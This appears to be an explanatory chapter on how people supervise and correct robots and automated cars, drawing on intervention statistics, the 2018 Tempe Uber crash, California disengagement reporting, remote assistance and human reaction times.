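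The returns on human effort for the real tasks need more caution. When the robot called for help in those test runs, an annotator judged whether a rescue was still possible, and Li and colleagues counted the run as a success if it was, though no one carried out the rescue. Return and success can also move in opposite directions. At stacking, Reward-DAgger's success without help rose from 75% to 80% in the last round, while its return fell from 0.731 to 0.643.

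Suppose a policy succeeds in 10 of 30 runs before corrections and in 30 of 30 afterwards. If the corrections had changed nothing, a gap that wide would arise about once in 70 million comparisons. Thirty runs are enough here because the effect is so large, but Gao and colleagues calculate that it takes about 356 runs per policy to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Even a policy that succeeds in 20 of 20 runs could still have a true success rate of about 83%.

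Researchers have often read too much into small differences in success rate. *VITAL* (2024) calls the improvement from corrections "clear", but with ten runs per policy, the gain was one extra success on one task (80% to 90%) and two on another (70% to 90%). A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 40% to 89% for 7 successes in 10 runs, and 60% to 98% for 9 in 10.

Scoring how far each run got, instead of marking it as a success or a failure, can reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which establishing a difference in performance took 18 runs with this kind of scoring instead of 80.

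More runs don't help if conditions change between tests. In *Mulligan*, the same policy threaded a nut onto a peg 29, 23 and 25 times in three sessions of 50 runs each. Ankile and colleagues also cite a worse case from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), in which a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in none of 8 from the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. A team that had retrained the policy between those tests would have blamed the corrections for the drop.

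*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to compare policies so that changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention affect them all about equally. The operator sets up one starting position, runs every policy from it in random order without knowing which is which, and then moves on to the next position.

### Checking for side effects

A higher average success rate can hide new failures. Ankile and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with a version that starts more of the supervised runs from positions where the policy has failed. They tested each version 300 times, from the same starting positions, on a task where the robot puts a pen in a holder. The new version succeeded in 78 runs where HG-DAgger failed, but failed in 43 where HG-DAgger succeeded. The net gain was 35 runs, or about 12 percentage points.

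Engineers can use the same paired test to compare a policy before and after corrections. A robot's behavior varies between runs, so some of the lost runs will be bad luck. Repeating each starting position several times shows which losses are real. It also helps to include difficult positions. One simulated policy in *Mulligan* succeeded 86% of the time, but a quarter of the starting positions accounted for about 95% of its failures.

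Training may also make a robot worse at other tasks. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training a VLA on demonstrations of new tasks raised its success rate on those tasks to 93%, but its success rate on tasks it had already learned fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of them falling to zero. Testing only the new tasks would have missed this drop. Adding recordings of the VLA doing the old tasks to the training data made the drop smaller.

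Corrections can also teach a robot to make recovery movements it doesn't need, such as putting down a mug it was holding properly and gripping it again. A success rate won't show this if the robot still finishes the task, so *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* counts these movements in successful runs.

Engineers also need to know whether a fix carries over to new situations. Bahety and colleagues tested this on a simulated coffee-mug task, using a method that turns takeovers and short descriptions into small programs. It succeeded in 84% of runs after eight corrections, while a version of HG-DAgger succeeded in 28% after three times as many. With 50 runs per method, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance.

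When a policy is tested on new objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that 100 runs with five mugs give a sample of only five for a claim about unseen objects. To test new rooms, the ARMADA researchers collected corrections for towel folding in three scenes and tested the policy in a fourth. Policies also need testing on new robots, since in the fleet experiments corrections from a single robot could make the policy much worse on other robots.

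### What a vendor's number leaves out

Companies that deploy robots usually publish a single favorable figure. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports in *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week. This shows that customers use the robots on a large scale, but not how much help the robots need. At that pace, people would intervene 80 times a week if the robots needed help once per 10,000 boxes, or 8,000 times if they needed it once per 100.

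In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two partners that use its models at customers' sites. A robot built by Ultra packed orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when it got stuck. For Weave, the other partner, the announcement defines autonomy as a share of total time, but it doesn't define the term for Ultra's shift.

If Ultra's figure is also a share of time, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human control. That could be one long intervention or about a hundred ten-second ones, which would interrupt the staff far more. The figure doesn't show whether someone watched the robot for the rest of the shift, how many robots each person looked after, or how many orders went out wrong. It also covers only one shift, which may not be typical.

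Still, 96.4% is impressive for a robot packing real orders. It shows that the robot could work most of a shift without anyone steering it, which success rates from short laboratory runs don't show.

Weave's figures are more useful for judging improvement. Its robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and adding Weave's own data to the model's initial training halved the number of interventions per load. Weave also counted how often the robot missed a grasp at least twice in a row, which fell by 42%. This second figure is evidence that the robot itself got better, because missed grasps happen whether or not anyone steps in, while fewer interventions could mean that the remote staff had become more tolerant.

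## Supervising an automated car from the driver's seat or from a distance

Ultra and Weave could choose which intervention figures to publish, but from 2014 California required companies testing automated cars to report every year how often a person took control. Engineers call each switch from automated to human driving a *disengagement*, and the safety driver in a test car has to write up each one.

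### The safety driver's job

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes how Uber's self-driving division defined the operator's job. The operator was supposed to watch both the road and the automated system, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, and take over if a collision threatened. She could take control immediately by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the center console.

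The system could also hand control back by itself. When the car was about to leave the area Uber had mapped, an early warning sounded, and the car slowed gradually if the operator didn't respond. After a sudden fault, the warning sounded only when the system disengaged.

When the operator took over, a tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially dangerous situation and the other for odd but harmless behavior. She pressed one if she could do so safely, then pulled over or finished the route before reporting to her supervisor. Until late 2017, a second person in the passenger seat tagged these events on a laptop.

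The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains testing rules adopted in 2026, gives test drivers similar duties. They must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated system's response to the road, and be ready to take over immediately.

### What engineers do with the record

Engineers first need to know why the driver took over, since many takeovers have nothing to do with bad driving. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a test of a learned driving policy on the Las Vegas Strip, where the operator had to take over in certain places regardless of how the car was driving. The car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator took over twice because of its behavior. After the researchers added a safety filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, with no takeovers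 because of its behavior.

The car drove itself for about 80% of the distance both times, so that share alone doesn't show whether the filter helped. The labels suggest that it did, but the distances were short. Even without any improvement, a second drive of that length would have had about a one-in-five chance of containing no such takeovers.

Engineers can then replay the moment in simulation. If a safety driver brakes because the car doesn't seem to be slowing for a cyclist, the recording can't show whether the car would have braked a moment later. To find out, engineers can load the sensor data from just before the takeover and let the same software keep driving. The result depends partly on how they model the cyclist, who might have swerved. They can also run new software on this and earlier takeovers to check that fixing one problem hasn't brought back another.

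They can also train the policy on what the driver did, as Kelly and colleagues did with HG-DAgger on a test track.

### Learning to drive from takeovers

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used the safety driver's decision to intervene as the main training signal. Their small electric car had one camera and no map, and it learned to follow a lane by reinforcement learning. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the run ended when the driver took over, so the total reward grew with the distance driven before that.

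The discount factor was 0.9 per step. Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 per step for its speed. A car that never needs a takeover has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it drifts toward the edge of the road and the driver takes over after five more steps, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1. Training therefore favors steering that keeps the car in its lane, although nobody has told the car where the lane is.

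Kendall and colleagues tested the car on 250 meters of private road, with a top speed of 10 km/h:

| Policy | Training | Meters per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw camera images | 35 runs, 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 runs, 15 minutes | No takeovers | 0 |

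These are the best results for each kind of policy, so a typical training session may have gone worse. Still, 15 minutes was enough for a car that started with no driving skill to drive the whole road by itself.

The system also had an "undo" command that deleted a run and restored the network to its previous state. The driver used it when she had taken over for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, usually because someone else wanted to use the road. This solves a problem left open in *RLIF*, where taking over for an unrelated reason penalizes a good action.

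Kendall and colleagues point out that the car might learn to avoid difficult maneuvers, such as turning right in Britain, which means crossing oncoming traffic. This would be an adversarial state incentive of the kind Langlois and Everitt describe. The training signal from takeovers also weakens as the car improves. A car that needs one takeover every 10,000 miles would drive for more than 300 hours at 30 miles an hour between takeovers.

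*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a real car trained with a proxy value function, as in the proxy value propagation method. During the first 10,000 steps, the car behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often. The driver took over less often as training continued to step 40,000, by which point the car could drive straight but its speed still fluctuated. By step 80,000 it completed the route without help, which is better evidence of learning than the falling takeover rate.

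Companies collect takeovers from road tests, but academic researchers have had little access to them, so Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated takeovers in a simulator for *TakeAD*. They trained an *end-to-end* driving policy, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path and into steering, throttle and brake commands. The supervisor was a program that had the exact position of every road user. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount.

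Training then had two stages. The first used DAgger to copy the supervisor's takeovers. The second taught the policy to prefer the supervisor's action to its own, using this loss:

loss = −log σ(β log p_s − β log p_o − γ) + log σ(−γ)

Here p_s is the probability the policy gives the supervisor's action, p_o is the probability of the policy's most likely action, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β and γ are both 0.1. If p_s is 0.1 and p_o is 0.6, the loss is about 0.10. If training moves them to 0.3 and 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.015, and it reaches zero when the supervisor's action becomes the policy's most likely one. Copying raises p_s but doesn't specifically target the action that caused the takeover, whereas this loss lowers that action's probability.

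The researchers tested the policies on 220 simulated routes:

| Training after the demonstrations | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed on time without violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| One round, copying only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| One round, preferences only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| One round, both stages | 65.9 | 34.9% |
| Four rounds, both stages | 71.4 | 40.8% |
| The supervising program itself | 96.3 | 83.5% |

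The gain from four rounds is about 3.5 standard errors, so the takeovers almost certainly helped. The case for using both stages is weaker, because after one round the gap between preferences alone and both stages was 1.7 percentage points, well within one standard error.

Improvement stopped after the fourth round, at about half the supervisor's success rate. Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the base network, which detects traffic lights but doesn't recognize whether they are red or green. The supervisor gets the light's color directly from the simulator. When it stops at a red light, the recording pairs braking with inputs that give the policy no clear reason to brake, so more takeovers won't fix the problem.

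The supervising program also never got bored or looked away, which real safety drivers do.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator on board. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensor data and a camera facing the operator:

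| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looked down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the pedestrian; classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle; predicted that she would stay still, then that she would move along the next lane | Looking down |
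| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classified her as "other," partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path; started a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |
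| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Off | Braked |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software misinterpreted the data. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking steadily toward the car's lane. It also had no way to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second, but the system didn't alert her when it began. The car traveled about 19 meters during the delay. After that, the software would brake hard only if braking at up to 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) could prevent the collision entirely. Braking at that limit couldn't prevent it, so the car began to slow gently instead of braking hard to reduce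 the force of the impact as much as possible.

Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system disabled it during automated driving. Engineers worried that the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed.

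The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone, including one unbroken stretch of 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no activity. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

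The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also connected her behavior to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine poorly when it rarely fails. Research in settings from air traffic control to industrial plants has found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator had driven this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times, with each uneventful trip making it easier to believe that nobody needed to watch.

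The NTSB found that Uber had done little to counter this. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second person in each car, which removed both a second observer and a reminder to pay attention. Supervisors could check the camera recordings but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used them to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy; it fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The board also criticized Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

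When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking active and limited speeds to 25 miles an hour. It had also removed the braking delay. In a replay of the crash, software from September 2018 recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Finding and fixing the software's faults was easier than ensuring that an operator would still be paying attention on the 74th trip.

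### California's disengagement reports

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers December 2024 to November 2025, the latest year available. Cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on public roads, nearly half of them (4.192 million) without a safety driver in the car.

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the reports to compare companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. It said Waymo's cars drove nearly 20,000 miles per disengagement and Zoox's 60,000, while Nuro's drove fewer than 700. Nuro logged fewer than 160,000 test miles, so it had around 230 disengagements. The group was opposing a ballot measure, backed by Nuro's partner Uber, that would restrict injured people's rights to hire lawyers on contingency fees.

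The DMV warns that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies, so these figures don't show that Zoox's cars drive three times as well as Waymo's. A company can reduce its count by testing on easy roads, or by telling its drivers to give the car more time before they take over. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies have also questioned the value of the data.

Even the definition of a disengagement is unclear. According to the DMV's statement of reasons, the old rule covered any deactivation of automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a narrower definition, limited to technical failures and cases where safety required a takeover. Two companies with identical cars could therefore report very different numbers, depending on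 whether they counted precautionary deactivations.

The reports also exclude tests in other states, commercial service under a deployment permit, and systems that count only as driver assistance. According to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026), Tesla reported no automated test miles in California for the sixth year in a row, so ranking companies by fewest disengagements would put Tesla first.

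On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that drop disengagement reports, which the DMV said "did not provide meaningful safety insights." Companies must instead report cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, hard braking during tests, miles driven, crashes, and cases where a test driver took over because of a *system failure*. The DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from driving reliably.

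Commenters on the draft had asked for this change, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. It should make the numbers easier to interpret, but it may also remove some useful warnings. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the Tempe trip, but it misjudged a pedestrian. If the operator had looked up and braked in time, the new rules might not have counted her takeover as a response to a system failure, even though it would have exposed a flaw that could kill someone.

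### Test drivers hurt by sudden braking

Unlike the Tempe car, which braked too little, some automated cars have since hurt their test drivers by braking too much. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. The numbers come from US workplace safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained.

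Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that as of July 2026 their test cars still braked too hard when the system wrongly detected something on the road. One said the whole system sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly, even at high speed. A Waymo car's fast-turning steering wheel caught a driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Another Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path.

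Nobody can work out how dangerous the job is from this count without knowing the hours or miles driven. The car that stopped for the children may also have been right to stop. But the accounts do show a limit to correcting a car by taking control. A driver who sees that the car isn't braking can press the pedal herself, but she can't undo a stop that has already thrown her against the seat belt. Keeping her hands close to the wheel so that she can take over quickly also means that a sudden turn of the wheel can injure them.

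California's new hard-braking reports may show how common these stops are. They cover events in which a car slows by at least 3 meters per second and decelerates at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. They cover only events on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, so they won't include sudden stops on city streets with lower limits.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

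When a company removes the safety driver, people can still help the car from a distance. California distinguishes two ways of doing this. A *remote driver* does some or all of the driving in real time, as in teleoperation. A *remote assistant* gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the car continues to drive itself.

Suppose a delivery truck blocks the lane and the car stops behind it. A remote driver would steer around the truck using the car's video feed. A remote assistant might confirm that the truck is parked, or propose a path around it, and the car would then drive around the truck while checking for oncoming traffic. Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection, because at 30 miles an hour a car travels about 4 meters during a delay of 0.3 seconds. If a remote assistant's answer is delayed, the car usually just waits longer behind the truck.

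Neither kind of remote worker fully replaces the person in the driver's seat. A safety driver, like the supervisor in a human-gated system, can catch errors that the car doesn't detect. Remote assistance is closer to robot-gated takeover, because the car usually has to request it. In Tempe, the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Nothing would have triggered a request for remote help before then, and 1.2 seconds was too short to get an answer. The car has to avoid collisions by itself, and remote staff mostly help it get moving again.

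Remote assistance also produces different training data than a takeover does. A takeover recording contains steering and braking that a policy can copy, but a remote assistant's answer, such as "yes, you can go around the truck", doesn't.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces standards for remote staff, who need a driver's license and training. The Assembly's briefing adds that the DMV accepts foreign licenses, so remote staff can work from outside the United States. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. By comparison, taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after driving for 12 hours in a day.

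The number of staff a company needs depends on whether its cars need help at different times. Suppose 300 cars each need one minute of help per hour. Five people could just handle the load if the requests arrived evenly. If all 300 cars stopped at once, the last would wait an hour.

Something similar happened to Waymo on December 20, 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. According to the Assembly's briefing, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. The company has since updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better. From July 1, 2026, California requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, so they need enough staff for emergencies, not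 just ordinary days.

Waymo operates on a much larger scale than its rivals in California, where its cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses human drivers who supervise its driver-assistance software, CBT News reports. These drivers correct the car much as safety drivers do, but their takeovers don't appear in California's test reports. Tesla also runs a limited robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, where the rules are less extensive. Richman mentions a former Tesla employee who described the company's robotaxi testing in Texas as dangerous and poorly supervised.

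Nuro is at an earlier stage. On November 24, 2026, it announced that it had begun testing without safety drivers in the Bay Area, using Lucid electric cars that will carry Uber's customers. According to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), the partners' test cars in Houston still have safety operators. Employees will take the first driverless rides in the Bay Area, and the public launch has slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027.

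California now requires companies to test passenger cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before they can test without one. Nuro drove about three times that distance in the state in 2025. Testing for 50,000 miles can expose common faults, but a fault that appears once in a million miles has only about a 5% chance of showing up. Nuro's rate of fewer than 700 miles per disengagement does not show whether it removed its safety drivers too soon. Many of those takeovers may have been precautionary, and the software had a year to improve between the end of the period measured and the driverless tests.

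## Correcting a robot that is faster or more skilled than its supervisor

A driver supervising an automated car has to notice an error, decide what to do and act before the car hits something. Researchers have measured how long people take to do this, and that time limits how fast a machine can move while someone can still correct it.

### How long a person needs

Pressing a button as soon as something appears on a screen is one of the quickest responses people can make. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured an average of 0.231 seconds in 1,469 adults, or 0.213 seconds after subtracting monitor and mouse delays. People take longer when they have to choose a response. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites two large studies in which middle-aged people took an average of 0.56 and 0.73 seconds to pick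 one of four responses.

Drivers of automated cars need even more time, because they have to look up, understand the traffic and get their hands and feet to the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over after a warning or a critical event. They averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.61 seconds when holding a device such as a phone. Averages across experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest group had little reason to hurry because it had a 60-second countdown.

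Nearly all of these experiments used simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They also point out that some drivers need much longer, so a car that allows only the average time will not give them enough.

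Spoken corrections have their own delay. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system that lets people change a robot's movements by talking to it while it scratches, feeds or washes them. The movement changed an average of 1.7 seconds after the person finished speaking. The language model took 1.3 seconds to interpret the sentence, and the planner took 0.4 seconds to work out the new path. A faster language model would shorten this delay, but the person would still need about two seconds to say "lower, and keep it upright."

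The table converts these times into distances for a car at 30 meters per second (67 miles an hour) and into actions for a robot arm that acts 50 times a second:

| Delay | Seconds | Car travels | Arm makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button when something appears | 0.21 | 6 m | 11 actions |
| Choosing one of four responses | 0.56–0.73 | 17–22 m | 28–36 actions |
| One second | 1 | 30 m | 50 actions |
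| Taking over, manufacturers' cases | 1.14 | 34 m | 57 actions |
| Changing the movement after a spoken sentence | 1.7 | 51 m | 85 actions |
| Taking over, average of experiments | 2.72 | 82 m | 136 actions |
| Three seconds | 3 | 90 m | 150 actions |
| Taking over while holding a device | 3.61 | 108 m | 180 actions |

The driving figures probably overstate the delay for an operator who already has her hands on the controls and expects trouble.

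A driver also needs time to steer or brake once she has control. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed suggest giving her between 5 and 15 seconds in total. On average, drivers in these studies took 2.65 seconds to take over and had another 6.00 seconds to spare. To give a driver those 8.65 seconds at 30 meters per second, the car would have to recognize the problem about 260 meters ahead. But in the real-car tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane, which is less time than many people need to choose one of four buttons.

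These figures also assume that she is paying attention. According to *Underload on the Road*, people get worse at spotting rare events during a long watch. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and, as with automation complacency, when the events are rare.

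The evidence from driving is mixed. In the simulator study *Mind the road*, time had no significant overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards, but their responses slowed slightly during partly automated driving and stayed about the same during manual driving.

### Where robots are already faster

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its best time for two laps of an 11-gate course, with gate openings 1.5 meters wide, was 16.56 seconds, or about one gate every 0.8 seconds. A small neural network on board sent commands to its motors 500 times a second. The drone reached 100 kilometers an hour, and at that speed it travels about 6 meters in the time a person needs to press a button.

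Human pilots can fly nearly as fast. The two who lost in the semifinals then raced each other and finished in 19.14 and 19.71 seconds, compared with 16.59 for the drone in its semifinal. They can do this because they know the course and plan each turn before they reach it. A supervisor can't plan a correction in advance because she doesn't know what mistake the drone will make.

People can still win these races. In *On Your Own* (2025), an autonomous drone was competitive with a champion but did not clearly beat him in an arena where engineers had no exact measurements of the drone's position to tune it with. In January 2026, the world champion Minchan Kim beat a drone built by the Technology Innovation Institute's racing team in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The score was four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in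 the last race and failed to recover (DroneDJ, 2026). The same team had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds (Bernama). People are good at recovering from that kind of mistake, but nobody could take over in time when the drone passes a gate every 0.8 seconds.

Robot arms have also outperformed some of the people who teach them. In the fleet experiments, the final policies succeeded more often than the operators on every task. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a single demonstration to train an arm to insert a plug. The demonstration took 99 steps and the trained policy took 54, but the researchers knowingly chose a demonstration that wasn't the best possible, so the gap would have been smaller with a skilled operator.

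The policy that stacks three cups in about 3.5 seconds leaves a supervisor even less time to make a correction. If it made a mistake at the start and she took 2.72 seconds to take over, she would have about 0.8 seconds left to fix it.

### A supervisor who is too slow

A supervisor who can't intervene in time can still judge the run afterward. She can spend 14 seconds replaying the cup stacking at quarter speed, see that the second cup was off center, and mark the run as a failure.

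Her corrections are less useful for imitation, though. By the time she has control, the cups have fallen, so the recording shows only the recovery. She also recovers at human speed, so a policy that copies her may learn to slow down wherever she used to step in.

Methods that mark the steps before a takeover as bad need to mark more steps when the robot acts faster. Sirius's operator took about two seconds to react, which was 15 steps for that robot but would be 100 for an arm acting 50 times a second. Marking more steps will also label more good actions as bad.

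### A supervisor who is less skilled

More time doesn't help a supervisor who is less skilled than the robot. HG-DAgger treats every action she takes as correct, so it trains the policy toward her level even where the policy was already better.

Whether her takeovers help depends on how often the robot would have failed without her. Suppose she steps in on 80% of the runs that are about to fail and, by mistake, on 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. After she takes over, she fails 19% of the time, which is roughly the operators' failure rate in the fleet experiments. The table compares a weak robot with a strong one over 1,000 runs:

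| | Robot that fails 40% of the time | Robot that fails 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail without her | 400 | 30 |
| Needed takeovers | 320 | 24 |
| Runs she saves | 259 | 19 |
| Needless takeovers | 60 | 97 |
| Runs she ruins | 11 | 18 |
| Net gain in successful runs | 248 | 1 |

The supervisor is equally skilled in both cases, but her work gains almost nothing with the strong robot. It also produces poor training data, because 97 of the 121 takeovers come from runs that the robot would have finished by itself. Engineers can discard the runs she ruined, but the runs where she succeeded clumsily stay in the data.

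Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it rewards outcomes. With HIL-SERL, the supervisor's clumsy action loses its influence once the robot finds a better one. RECAP benefits less because it marks all the supervisor's corrections as good.

But rewarding outcomes works only if someone can judge them. This is easy with a plug, which is either in the socket or not. It was harder in Wang and colleagues' study, in which 18 people aged 74 to 90 tried BRIDGE and two other versions of the robot. One version paused when a person spoke and then carried on exactly as before.

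When participants told that robot to scratch a marked spot on their forearm, they could see that it hadn't moved there. At least three quarters of them rated their success at 2 or lower on a seven-point scale. When they told it to wash their arm more gently or firmly, at least three quarters rated their success at 5 or higher, and the ratings weren't significantly lower than for the robot that obeyed. Some participants said they had felt the force change.

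The robot may have been washing them acceptably from the start, which would explain some of the high ratings. But if engineers used these ratings as a reward, a robot that ignored people would score nearly as well as one that listened to them. The same problem arises whenever the result is hard to see. For example, a supervisor who can't tell a sound weld from one that will crack can't use her judgment to train a robot to weld better than she does.

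### Slowing down, stopping and asking

Slowing the robot near danger gives its supervisor more time. Suppose a driver takes 2.25 seconds to respond and the car then brakes at 7 meters per second squared. The car needs 132 meters to stop from 30 meters per second, but 50 meters from 15 meters per second. BRIDGE limits the robot's hand to 0.1 meters per second, so the hand moves at most 23 centimeters in 2.25 seconds.

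A slower robot may also need less correction. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of their drone's controller and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable version took about 23 seconds to fly the two laps and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights.

A robot can slow down in the right places only if it recognizes where the danger is. Otherwise it will move through the danger at full speed, as the car in Tempe did. Some tasks, such as flipping an object in a pan, also can't be done slowly.

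A robot that stops and asks for help doesn't need its supervisor to react quickly. This works for an arm holding a mug, which can wait for a minute, but not for a car in the fast lane of a highway. BRIDGE pauses the robot while the language model interprets each sentence, and asks a question if the meaning is unclear, which happened with 17% of sentences. All participants liked the questions, but they disagreed about the robot's spoken confirmations of ordinary changes, which one participant expected to become annoying over time.

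Asking aloud also gets a person's attention. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, drivers responded 0.58 seconds sooner when the car warned them than when it didn't. They responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone, although few studies tested this. Practice also helped, as drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first.

If a supervisor fails 19% of the time, stopping to ask her for help improves the result only when the robot's own chance of failure at that moment is higher than 19%. A robot that succeeds in 97% of runs should therefore ask rarely, and it needs a good estimate of its own risk to know when to ask.

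### Correcting the robot afterwards or in advance

The two-armed robot that can rewind by up to five seconds would leave someone who takes 2.72 seconds to react with 2.3 seconds to spare. But the entire cup-stacking task takes less than five seconds, so the operator of a robot that fast could just start the task again.

The supervisor could instead label each action in the recording, but this takes more work the faster the robot acts. Marking the whole run as a success or a failure takes one judgment, and with only these labels, FERT improved on policies that people had already corrected. A slow replay can also help a supervisor who is less skilled than the robot. For example, she may be unable to catch a falling cup but can see in the replay that the robot gripped it too low.

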